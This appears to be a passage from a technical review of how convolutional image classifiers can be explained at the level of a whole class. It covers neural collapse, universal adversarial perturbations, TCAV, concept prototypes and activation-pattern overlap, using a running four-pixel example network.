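If variability collapse were complete, channel $k$ would contribute the same amount, $w_{c,k}\,\mu_{c,k}$, for every training image of class $c$. Two training images with channel averages of (3,0) and (0,3) could not belong to the same class. More channels could count toward the class than did count, but both sets would be fixed for the class.

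Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet with 600 photographs per class. The variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, fell during training and kept falling after the training error reached zero. The spacing of the class means and their alignment with the weights also moved toward the predicted values.

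This is the best evidence that images of a class converge, and it comes from full-sized networks. But it covers only the images' final representations, and two photographs can have the same channel averages after passing through different gates in earlier layers, as A and C do in the four-pixel network.

### New images and earlier layers

Papyan and colleagues measured variability collapse on training images. For test images, they found that the network's decision rarely came to differ from the class with the nearest mean. That is weaker evidence of collapse, because an image can be nearest to a mean without being close to it. Suppose one class has its mean at (1.5,1.5) and another at (0,0). Images at (3,0) and (0,3) are both 2.1 from the first mean and 3 from the second, so the nearest-mean rule assigns both to the first class even though they use different channels.

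Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the variation of test images directly. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five of the same datasets, but not on ImageNet. In every combination of network and dataset, the test images did not collapse and varied much more than the training images. In some cases, such as VGG on CIFAR-10, even the training images still varied noticeably.

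Hui and colleagues also explain why new images cannot fully collapse onto the right class means. Such collapse would have to occur with training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten images would already classify new images as well as any classifier could. Variation among test images did shrink as they enlarged the training set, from 12,500 to 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. More data may therefore bring the images of a class closer together without making them coincide.

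They also studied classes that contain several kinds of thing. They trained ResNet-18 to separate animals (birds, cats, frogs and horses) from vehicles, saved the network at different stages, and then trained each saved version further to tell all eight original classes apart. Versions with more collapse on the first task ended up less accurate on the second. This fits the idea that collapse removes the differences between frogs and horses, which would favour a single explanation for "animal". The test is indirect, because the further training could change the whole network.

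*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the collapse hypothesis more broadly. Its discussion cites earlier studies of deep networks and of the brain's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, which found that the representations of a category's images did not shrink to a point. Papyan and colleagues' measurements are strong evidence that the representations of training images do converge under prolonged training. For a new photograph, the class mean gives only approximate contributions, and the error may be large for an unusual member of the class.

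Earlier layers show some convergence too. Hui and colleagues report a preliminary experiment with a fully connected network that had three hidden layers and was trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers across a range of networks and datasets, generally more in deeper layers. Almost all the reduction in variation within classes occurred in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth. Images of a class therefore start to become more alike well before the final weights apply, but partial collapse can still leave many gates in different states.

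### One pattern for most images

Universal perturbations provide evidence about the whole computation from pixels to score. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that, when added to images, makes a network misclassify most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for six networks trained on ImageNet. Each pattern changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see, but it changed the assigned class of 78% to 94% of 50,000 images not used to make it.

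This is surprising if each activation pattern comes with unrelated effective weights. Write $g_c(x)$ for the effective weights of class $c$ at image $x$. Adding a pattern $v$ changes the score by the sum of the effects in all the regions between $x$ and $x+v$:

$$s_c(x+v) - s_c(x) = \int_0^1 g_c(x+tv)^\top v \; dt$$

A fixed pattern $v$ can shift the score in the same direction for most images only if their effective weights share a component along $v$ despite their different gates. If the weights had nothing in common, the pattern would raise the score for some images and lower it for others, mostly by small amounts.

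Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared universal patterns with random ones of the same overall size in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The universal pattern changed the class of 85% of images, while the random pattern changed only 10%. They also found the smallest change that would alter the class of each image. The direction of this change depends on the difference between the two classes' effective weights at the border between them. Most of these directions lay close to a small subspace, so they could be approximated by combining a few basic directions. Random patterns from a subspace with 100 basic directions, out of roughly 150,000 possible, changed the class of nearly 38% of new images. The effective weights of different images therefore have much in common.

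These patterns make the network misclassify images, but not necessarily as a particular class. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied targeted patterns, which push images toward one chosen class. The table compares their results for the target "sea lion" with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' results for untargeted patterns. Both studies changed each pixel value by at most 10.

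| Network | Class changed by an untargeted pattern | Classified as "sea lion" under a targeted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | – |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | – |
| AlexNet | – | 49.4% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 78.9% | 58.4% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 70.6% |

Zhang and colleagues also compared VGG-19's scores for all classes when it received an image, a targeted pattern, or both together. In the example they analyse, the scores for both together correlated strongly with those for the pattern alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone, so the image acted as little more than noise added to the pattern.

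Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, come closer to a class-level explanation. For each class, they found fixed directions $d$ in the space of images along which the class score behaves in much the same way whatever the starting image. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding faint diamond stripes turned images of other classes into "frogs", and another pattern turned frogs into something else. They write the score approximately as

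$$s_c(x) \approx G(d^\top x) + H(\text{the rest of } x)$$

If this holds, one fixed function $G$ describes how the direction $d$ affects the class for every image. The function is often roughly symmetrical, so adding or subtracting the stripes raises the frog score. As in the four-pixel network, a fixed formula can describe this but a fixed template can't, because its weight on the stripes would raise the score in one case and lower it in the other.

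### Shared sensitivity and actual use

A network may be sensitive to a pattern that plays little part in how it scores ordinary photographs. In the four-pixel network, if we ignore the upper limit on pixel values, adding the stripes (0,1,0,1) raises the score of A from 3 to 4, of B and C from 3 to 6, and of flat grey from 0 to 3. But the stripes don't explain why A originally scored 3. Adding them changes A to (0,1,3,4). The one unit responsible for A's original score drops from 3 to 2, so the increase comes entirely from two units that were off and now add 1 each.

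Jetley and colleagues argue that this isn't usually the case in trained networks, because a network is vulnerable along the same directions it uses to classify, and suppressing its response to them also lowers accuracy. That would link the shared sensitivity to how the network normally classifies the image set as a whole, but it would not show that every image depends on the same directions. Similarly, a drop in accuracy after deleting a channel doesn't show that every image used that channel.

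Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, connect universal perturbations with neural collapse. They designed perturbations that draw the final-layer values of natural images together, and found stronger collapse with the perturbations than without them. A universal perturbation can therefore create convergence that the unaltered images lack, so its success does not measure how similar those images were.

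The sensitivity also varies between networks. For most pairs of networks, a "sea lion" pattern made for one produced "sea lion" in the other less than 0.4% of the time. The closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the main exception. Such a pattern therefore describes something particular to one trained network or to closely related ones. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that, in networks trained to resist perturbations, the directions that work best on individual images have no common component. Convolutional networks can evidently classify images without this kind of shared sensitivity.

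The patterns are also not unique. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five working patterns for GoogLeNet that were nearly at right angles to one another. A single pattern may also combine several objects. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) searched for one predictive pattern per class in ResNet-50 and found more than one object, at different positions, in the patterns for classes such as "ant" and "acorn".

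In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the information needed for classification is in such patterns. They used targeted patterns for ten broad classes of photographs and a ResNet-18. Parts of the patterns looked like the target class, including recognisable birds, trucks, and the heads of cats and dogs. They added the patterns to photographs and labelled each photograph with its pattern's target class instead of its real class, so that a new network trained on these photographs could learn only from the patterns. This network reached 23.2% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing. When each photograph had a pattern made specially for it, the accuracy was 74.5%.

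They then varied the number of images that each pattern had to work for. Accuracy was 57.4% with patterns made for eight images at a time, 34.3% with those for 16, and 19.1% with those for 256. Making the patterns for images of a single class hardly helped, giving 23.9%. Universal patterns contain some of what the network uses, but much less than patterns made for individual images, and those made for the most images contain the least.

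## The case for several explanations per class

Dividing up the class is one response to the weakness of patterns that must work for many images. This third view explains the class with a short, fixed set of patterns or concepts and records which of them each image relies on, since this can differ between images.

The record of which explanations each image relies on matters as much as the set of explanations. In the four-pixel network, "either filter responds somewhere" failed the use test because half of it didn't apply to an image with one edge. Recording that A and C rely on "right minus left" and B relies on "left minus right" fixes this. The image (0,3,0,0) gets brighter and then darker, so it relies on both filters, and a record with only one entry per image would misdescribe it. Methods that weigh each concept separately for each image avoid this problem, which affects methods that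 sort images into groups.

### Grouping the images

The simplest way to divide a class is to sort its photographs by how the network represents them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) did this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* to improve feature visualisation, which normally produces one picture per class. They suspected that a single picture of "bell pepper" mixes red and green peppers, or whole and cut ones, because nothing restricts the optimisation to one kind.

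Using CaffeNet and ImageNet, they recorded how each class's roughly 1,300 training images activated the 4,096 units of the last hidden layer. They compressed each record to 50 numbers and placed it on a flat map with t-SNE, which puts similar items close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and started an optimisation from the blurred result, maximising the same class score each time.

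The ten pictures for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", some pictures showed rows of seats and others showed the front of the building at night. When the researchers instead started the optimisation from a blend of two photographs from different clusters, it usually produced one kind or the other rather than a mixture. This suggests that the class score has several separate peaks.

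However, the researchers set the number of clusters to ten by hand, and k-means returns that many whatever the data look like. They judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether each one describes what the network uses for the photographs in its cluster. Some results suggest that the pictures may not always do so. One cluster contained photographs of stuffed peppers, but its picture showed a whole pepper, perhaps because the network gives the stuffing little weight. Some pictures made for "grocery store" scored highest as "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training photographs of fruit displays labelled "grocery store".

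More generally, two clusters can differ in ways that don't matter to the class, because the hidden layer responds to many features of a photograph, such as its background, that may hardly affect the class score.

### Testing one concept at a time

Another approach measures how a concept chosen by a person affects the score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", they record one layer's activity for pictures of striped things and for random pictures, and use these recordings to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped pictures.

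Let $f(x)$ be the activity of the layer for image $x$, and let $h$ be the function that the rest of the network applies to compute the class score. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the rate at which it changes as the activity moves along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive:

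$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}$$

Only the sign of an effect counts, so a tiny positive effect contributes as much as a large one. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

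"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" applies TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. It finds that stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and arms for "dumbbell". The user decides which concepts to test, so the method has no fixed number of patterns per class.

A test of TCAV's faithfulness used four networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a word written on each photograph. How often the word matched the class differed between training sets. Accuracy on photographs without words indicated how much a network relied on the picture. For "cab", all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a higher score than the word. For "cucumber", both the networks' reliance on the picture and the picture's TCAV score rose as the words matched the class less often. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps identified which of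 the two concepts was more important 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The experiment supports using TCAV to compare two concepts across a class, but it doesn't test whether TCAV can identify which concept a network relies on for a particular image.

### Why the layer matters

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, TCAV can't distinguish between images at the last convolutional layer. The score is then a fixed weighted sum of channel averages, so its derivative with respect to the output of channel $k$ at any of the $N$ positions is $w_k/N$, whatever the image. If $v_{k,p}$ is the entry of the concept vector for channel $k$ at position $p$, the sensitivity is

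$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} w_k \sum_{p} v_{k,p}$$

for every $x$. Either all images of the class have a positive sensitivity or none do, so the TCAV score is 1 or 0. If repeated runs average 0.8, this means that the concept vector changed between runs, not that 20% of the images respond differently. GoogLeNet and Inception V3 both have this structure, so extreme scores near their outputs partly reflect the architecture.

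In the four-pixel network, suppose that $v$ points along the three "right minus left" units. Raising their outputs raises the class score of every image, so the concept "gets brighter to the right" has a TCAV score of 1. This includes image B, although nothing in it gets brighter to the right and all three units are off. The TCAV score correctly shows that the concept can contribute to the class score, but not whether it did so in a particular image.

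At earlier layers, ReLUs lie between the measured activity and the class score, so the derivative depends on which ReLUs are active. In the four-pixel network, the concept "the third pixel is bright", measured at the pixels, has a sensitivity of 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so its TCAV score is one third. This score combines three images with different active paths and doesn't describe any of them. The calculation also produces a sign for each image, so a user could record those signs instead of reporting only the score.

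### One intervention for the whole class

In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) object to averaging gradients calculated one image at a time. A gradient treats the network as linear, which is accurate only close to the image in question or at the last linear layer. Calculating gradients separately also ignores what the images of a class have in common.

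Their alternative is to disturb all the images in the same way and see which features suffer. For each class, they look for the smallest pattern $\delta$ that, when subtracted from any training image of the class, makes the network choose another class. The pattern must also work after slight noise or rotation. A unit's importance is the average drop in its output over the $N$ images of the class, with negative values set to zero:

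$$s_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_j(x_i) - f_j(x_i-\delta)\big]\right)$$

They sum the importance of the units in each channel and use the totals as weights to combine the channels into a single detector for the class. A concept counts as important if the detector responds very differently to images of that concept than to unrelated images.

They tested the method on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. In one test, they trained small "student" networks to recognise each class from the detector's output alone. For comparison, they trained other students with importance values obtained by averaging gradients.

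| | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy on original images | 87.7% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Network's accuracy with the pattern subtracted | 9.7% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Student's accuracy, importance from the pattern | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.7% |
| Student's accuracy, importance from average gradients | 89.0% | 83.8% | 85.3% |

In a second test, they cut photographs into segments and treated each cluster of similar segments as a concept. Adding a class's five most important concepts to a blank image recovered over 74% of the network's original accuracy, and removing them from photographs eliminated over 45% of the original accuracy. Both effects were larger than with concepts ranked by TCAV.

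The results from the students show that the detector keeps information about the class, while the segment tests come closer to showing what the network uses. But the pattern is a universal perturbation limited to one class, so, as cautioned earlier, a shared weakness may not reveal what the network relied on in each photograph. It isn't obvious that such a pattern should exist. In the four-pixel network, no single pattern could reduce both A and B to a flat image, because it would have to match each of them up to a constant.

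The method produces one list of importance values per class and does not record which images use which concept. Wu and colleagues accept that a global explanation must give less weight to unusual examples. They point out, for example, that leaves matter for "tree" even though some trees have none.

### Grouping the heat maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) makes a heat map for each image and groups these maps instead of producing a single list per class. Because the heat maps show what affected the score, the groups depend on that and not on everything the network detected.

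The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and works backward through the network. It divides each unit's share of the score among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. The researchers shrink the maps to a common size and link the most similar ones in a graph. They then calculate the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph. If the graph falls into four nearly separate groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. The position of this jump, called the eigengap, suggests the number of groups.

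The best-known result concerns the class "horse" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 photographs. The analysis found four groups. The score depended on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on a source tag in the corner of the picture in the remaining two. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" classification, and pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the result from "car" to "horse".

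That classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method based on statistics of small image patches, not a convolutional network. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from images given to a convolutional network trained on similar data, the network's output hardly changed. For that network, one group of aeroplane heat maps highlighted the padding added at the edges to make photographs square. The padding in aeroplane photographs was usually plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the output.

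Other convolutional networks may still use the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that, for a VGG-16 trained on the same collection, the heat map of a horse photograph gave the tag high relevance. The groups found for a class in one trained classifier therefore may not exist in another.

Two of the four groups for "horse" also seem to describe the same evidence. One contained tags in upright photographs and the other contained tags in wide ones. The four-pixel network shows why heat maps can mislead in this way:

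| Image | Effective weight × pixel value | From "right minus left" | From "left minus right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0,3,0) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (0,3,0,0) | 0 | 3 |
| C | (0,3,0,0) | 3 | 0 |

Grouping the images by heat map puts B with C, although the network relies on different channels for the two. Grouping them by channel contributions puts A with C. Grouping by heat map can therefore separate images where the network uses the same feature in different places, and combine images where it uses different features in the same place.

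In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended the method to ImageNet and to contributions measured inside a VGG-16. They tried between 2 and 32 clusters per class and measured how well separated they were. For "laptop", the separation was clearest at the pixel level, where one cluster contained almost identical pictures of the same laptop. For "swimming trunks", it was clearest at an intermediate layer, where two of the most distinct clusters showed ordinary swimming trunks and a third showed men's bare chests.

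They also tested the method on networks where they knew what evidence was available. They trained ten small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and for each network they gave a fifth of the images of one digit a special colour. The clusters were well separated for six of the ten digits. For most of these six, colouring all the test images greatly reduced accuracy, which showed that the network had learned to use the colour. But the method missed the effect of colour on predictions for the digit 8, where the clusters weren't distinct. For the digit 1, the clusters were distinct even though colour had comparatively little effect.

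The results on photographs were also mixed. After further training on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy collapsed when the outline of jigsaw pieces was added to every test image, but adding a watermark found in a "garbage truck" cluster hardly changed it. A distinct cluster is therefore a reason to test a feature, but the feature may have little effect.

### Grouping by concept relevance

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) avoid some of the problems of pixel maps by grouping images by the internal features that contributed to the class score. They define a concept as whatever a single neuron in a chosen layer responds to. For each image, they use LRP to compute a list $\nu$ of every concept's relevance to that score.

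They then describe the lists for a class's training images as a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Each mean $\mu_i$ is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the proportion of the class that follows it, and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how much the concepts vary and which ones vary together. A new image belongs to the prototype under which its list $\nu$ is most likely, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows what is unusual about the image. In one photograph of a flamingo, the network relied more on water and less on the colour red than in the prototype.

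The researchers used VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. To test faithfulness on 20 ImageNet classes, they took an image's nearest prototype, switched off its most relevant concepts one by one, and measured how far the class score fell. Higher values in the first row below mean a larger fall.

| | Prototypes from relevance | Prototypes from average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0) | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.1, 13.1, 5.9 |
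| New images assigned to the right group | 56.4%, 66.5%, 71.3% | 24.8%, 41.6%, 36.1% |

The experiment in the second row combined eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, so that the groups were known in advance, and made one prototype for each class. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Relevance separates the groups much better than activity does. Groups within one class may be harder to tell apart, because the network isn't directly trained to separate them.

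Dreyer and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes and found that using more didn't significantly improve overall faithfulness. Additional prototypes helped for the first few concepts switched off, but fewer prototypes seemed to do better for the later ones. This somewhat weakens the third view, because a single prototype per class did about as well on this test as several. Using several did improve the assignment of images to known groups and the detection of unusual images.

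### Splitting a class into concepts

A list of concepts allows an image to combine several explanations, whereas a group gives each image only one. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) extracts six concepts for each ImageNet class. The method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly, and records the outputs of all channels at each position in one layer. It removes positions that count against the class and gives more weight to those that count strongly for it.

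If the results form the rows of a matrix $A$, the next step approximates it by two smaller matrices without negative numbers:

$$A \approx E\,V$$

The six rows of $V$ are the concepts, each a combination of channels. The matrix $E$ gives the amount of each concept at every position in every image. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, can only add concepts, so one can't cancel another. For each concept, Herdt and Otero Baguer find the small crop from the validation photographs that matches it best, and they use these six crops as the explanation.

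They joined the six crops into one image and tested whether the network assigned it to the class. Crops from photographs of the class might pass simply because they show enough of the object, so in a stricter version they used only crops from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", the crops came from pictures classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, in two cases, a volleyball. The network classified the joined image as a basketball.

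| Network and layer | Any crops | Only crops from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-34, earlier layer | 34.3% | 20.0% |

The figures are the percentages of the 1,000 classes that passed. The difference between the layers fits the structure of these networks. Only pooling and fixed weights follow the last convolutional layer, so evidence from separate crops is largely additive. Concepts from the earlier layer pass through more gates, where neighbouring crops can interfere with each other.

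The test shows that six concepts together are often sufficient for the class. It doesn't show that photographs of basketballs normally contain all six, or that any one photograph relies on them. The matrix $E$ could record this, but Herdt and Otero Baguer use only $V$.

### What an average hides

All these methods average at some point, which can hide what the network uses in each image. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the network may rely on the wheelhouse of one ship, the sails of another and the bow of a third, but the average heat map just highlights the centre of the image. Averaging signed values can be worse, because opposite effects cancel, as they did for the templates of A and B.

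TCAV counts the signs of a concept's effects, so large effects cannot cancel small ones. But if a concept raises the class score for half of the inputs in a class and lowers it for the other half, its TCAV score is 0.5. The significance test treats 0.5 as the expected score of a meaningless concept, so it would discard this concept even though it divides the class.

The obvious reply is to average within groups instead of over the whole class. Let $r_i$ be the explanation of image $i$, written as a list of numbers, with mean $\bar r$ for the class and mean $\bar r_j$ for group $j$, which has $n_j$ images. The total variation then splits exactly into two parts:

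$$\sum_i \|r_i-\bar r\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_j n_j\|\bar r_j-\bar r\|^2}_{\text{shown by the groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_j\sum_{i\in j}\|r_i-\bar r_j\|^2}_{\text{still hidden}}$$

The total for the channel contributions of A, B and C is 12. Putting A and C in one group and B in another leaves no variation within either group. In practice, some variation remains, but it can be reported, as Dreyer and colleagues do for each prototype with the matrices $\Sigma_i$.

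The reply works only for the quantities being averaged. For the heat maps of A, B and C, the total is also 12, and grouping B with C again hides no difference between their maps. But B and C use different channels, so a grouping can fit the chosen explanations perfectly and still hide a difference in how the network computed the score.

### How many groups

The number of patterns also depends heavily on the method:

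| Method | Patterns per class | How the number was set |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10 | by hand |
| Kim and colleagues | one score per concept tested | by the user |
| Wu and colleagues | one list of importance values, up to 5 concepts in the tests | by hand |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | 4 for "horse" (Fisher vector classifier) | by the eigengap |
| Anders and colleagues | 2 to 32 | by trying a range |
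| Dreyer and colleagues | one or more | by hand |
| Herdt and Otero Baguer | 6 | by hand |

Critics can therefore object that the "ten" in "this class has ten explanations" is a software setting. Nguyen and colleagues say that how to find the true number is an open question, and Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing it automatically to future work. The eigengap is less arbitrary, but it only helps if the data contain a clear jump, and it counted the source tag twice.

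Defenders can reply that no single number of prototypes has to be correct, just as a map has no single correct scale. They can consider a group of pictures credible if it persists when the number changes. In an example from Dreyer and colleagues, one group in the class "carton" shows cats sitting in boxes, and the network uses features of the cats as evidence for "carton". These pictures stand out as unusual when there are few prototypes and get their own prototype when there are more.

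Dreyer and colleagues fitted prototypes to different subsets of the images and found that the results agreed less as the number of prototypes grew. The coarse divisions are therefore more reliable than the fine ones, and a claim about a particular small group needs to be tested with its own intervention, such as removing the cats.

### Whether a long list still explains the class

Adding groups reduces the hidden variation until each image has its own group, and the class explanation is then just a collection of explanations of individual images. With about 1,300 training images per class, ten groups still summarize the class, but several hundred would not.

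There can be strong reasons to add concepts to a class's list. Herdt and Otero Baguer's six concepts for "Alaskan malamute" failed their test. The network gave the joined crops a probability of 0.14 for that class and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog", so the list described dogs of this type in general. When they extracted six concepts that distinguish malamutes from Siberian huskies, the probability of "Alaskan malamute" rose to 0.50. But using six concepts to distinguish malamutes from each of ImageNet's 999 other classes would require 5,994, although many would presumably overlap.

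Defenders can answer that nobody needs the full list at once. A person who wants to know why the network chose "malamute" over "husky" needs only the six concepts for that comparison. Defenders can also set a standard for length, such that a list explains a class if it is much shorter than the list of images and applies to new images without adding entries. This standard makes the objection measurable, and it resembles the merging of linear regions, where a few models could replace thousands.

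However, one formula or prototype may predict the class score about as well as several, so prediction alone can't show whether a class needs more than one explanation. The case for several explanations depends on images in different groups failing for different reasons. If they do, switching off one group's concepts should lower the scores of that group's images much more than those of the other groups. The source-tag experiment comes close to testing this, but for a classifier that isn't a neural network. For convolutional networks, the nearest equivalent is Dreyer and colleagues' deletion test, in which using several prototypes instead of one made little overall difference.

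## How much of their activation pattern images of one class share

If all images of a class had the same activation pattern, they would lie in one linear region and share one exact explanation. If they shared no more gates than images of different classes do, a fixed explanation would have little to describe. Several research groups have counted gates to see where trained networks fall between these extremes, mostly using small networks and handwritten digits.

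### Pairs of digits in LeNet-5

One direct count comes from research on software testing. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wanted test images that exercise as much of a network as possible, much as programmers try to run every line of their code. To check that different images exercise different parts, they compared which units were active in LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, for 100 pairs of images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits, all from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first two rows of the table give their averages, and the other rows are calculated from them.

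| | Same digit | Different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Active units per image, out of 268 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Active for both images | 74.2 | 45.9 |
| Active for only one of the two | 19.8 | 75.4 |
| Overlap expected if each image activated units at random | 26.4 | 26.1 |

Two images of the same digit share most of their active units, but each has about ten that the other lacks. They normally lie in different linear regions, so the exact explanation of one may not hold for the other. Even images of different digits share far more active units than expected by chance, so some units must be active for many digits.

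The figure of 20 is only an estimate of how many gates differ. Pei and colleagues count a unit as active when its output exceeds a threshold. They use thresholds from 0 to 0.75 in their experiments and don't give the value in their description of this count. If the threshold is above zero, a unit whose gate is on for both images can count as active for only one of them.

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, plotted the output of every unit in LeNet-5 and two related networks for 100 images of each digit. Sorting the images by digit produced clearly visible bands, so they infer that an image's class largely determines which units it activates. The plots support a strong resemblance between the activation patterns of images of the same digit, but Pu and colleagues didn't count the overlap, and 20 units could easily differ without visibly changing the bands.

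### Channels counted as units

LeNet-5 has far more than 268 units if each position of each filter counts separately. The standard version has two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 channels, two hidden layers with 120 and 84 units, and ten outputs. We get Pei and colleagues' total by counting each channel once after convolution and once after pooling, and each output once before and once after the softmax:

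$$2\times 6 + 2\times 16 + 120 + 84 + 2\times 10 = 268$$

Counting channels also gives the reported totals of 14,888 neurons for VGG-16 and 16,168 for VGG-19, so a "neuron" in the convolutional layers is almost certainly a whole channel.

The overlap by channel can be much higher than the overlap by unit. In the four-pixel network, A and C share their only active channel but no active unit. Similarly, if one handwritten seven is slightly further left than another, the two images may activate the same channels of LeNet-5 at different positions. The true number of differing gates could then be well above 20.

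However, only 44 of the 268 entries are channels, so on average at least 30 of the 74 shared units must lie outside the convolutional part of the network. Another 204 entries are ordinary hidden units with one gate each. The count therefore reflects LeNet-5's fully connected layers more than it reflects convolution. ResNet and other networks that end in global average pooling don't have such hidden layers.

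### From pairs to a whole class

A large overlap between pairs of images doesn't show that the whole class shares a core of active units. Suppose that 65 units are on for every image of a digit, and that 38 others are each on for a random half of the images. On average, an image then has 84 active units and shares 74.5 of them with another image. But 95 units that are each on for a random 88% of the images would give almost the same averages, and in a class of several thousand images, none of them would be on for every image.

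In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) searched directly for a part of the activation pattern that images of a class share. They work in formal verification, where researchers try to prove that a network gives the right label to every input in some set. The set is usually a small box around a known image, meaning all images whose pixels each differ from it by no more than a fixed amount. On MNIST, even the two most similar images of a digit differ in some pixel by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.05 was the largest difference allowed in a 2021 verification competition. Proofs for such boxes around training images therefore don't cover new images, so Geng and colleagues described each class by its gates instead.

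Their algorithm runs all training images of a class through the network and records the share $p_k$ for which each unit $k$ is on. A threshold $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1 then determines which units must be on (the set $A$) and which must be off (the set $D$):

$$A = \{k : p_k \ge \delta\}, \qquad D = \{k : p_k \le 1-\delta\}$$

An image follows the class pattern if every unit in $A$ is on and every unit in $D$ is off. The remaining units can be either on or off.

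At $\delta = 1$, the pattern includes only the gates that have the same state for all training images of the class. Lowering $\delta$ adds gates whose state varies a little between images. This makes the pattern more specific, but fewer images match it because an image has to match every gate. If a pattern had 100 gates and each independently matched 99% of the images, about 37% of the images would match all of them.

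The table shows how many MNIST test images follow the patterns. The last two columns add up Geng and colleagues' figures for all ten digits.

| $\delta$ | Zeros that follow the pattern for 0, out of 980 | Other digits that follow the pattern for 0 | All test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 97.5% | 208 |
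| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 7.8% | 0 |

The top row is good evidence of a common core for each digit, since almost all new images follow a pattern derived from the training images. But in the bottom row, over 90% of images depart from their digit's pattern in at least one gate that has a usual state for the class. Geng and colleagues originally define $\delta$ as the minimum share of a class's training images that follow the whole pattern. Their algorithm, which they describe as approximate, doesn't guarantee that minimum.

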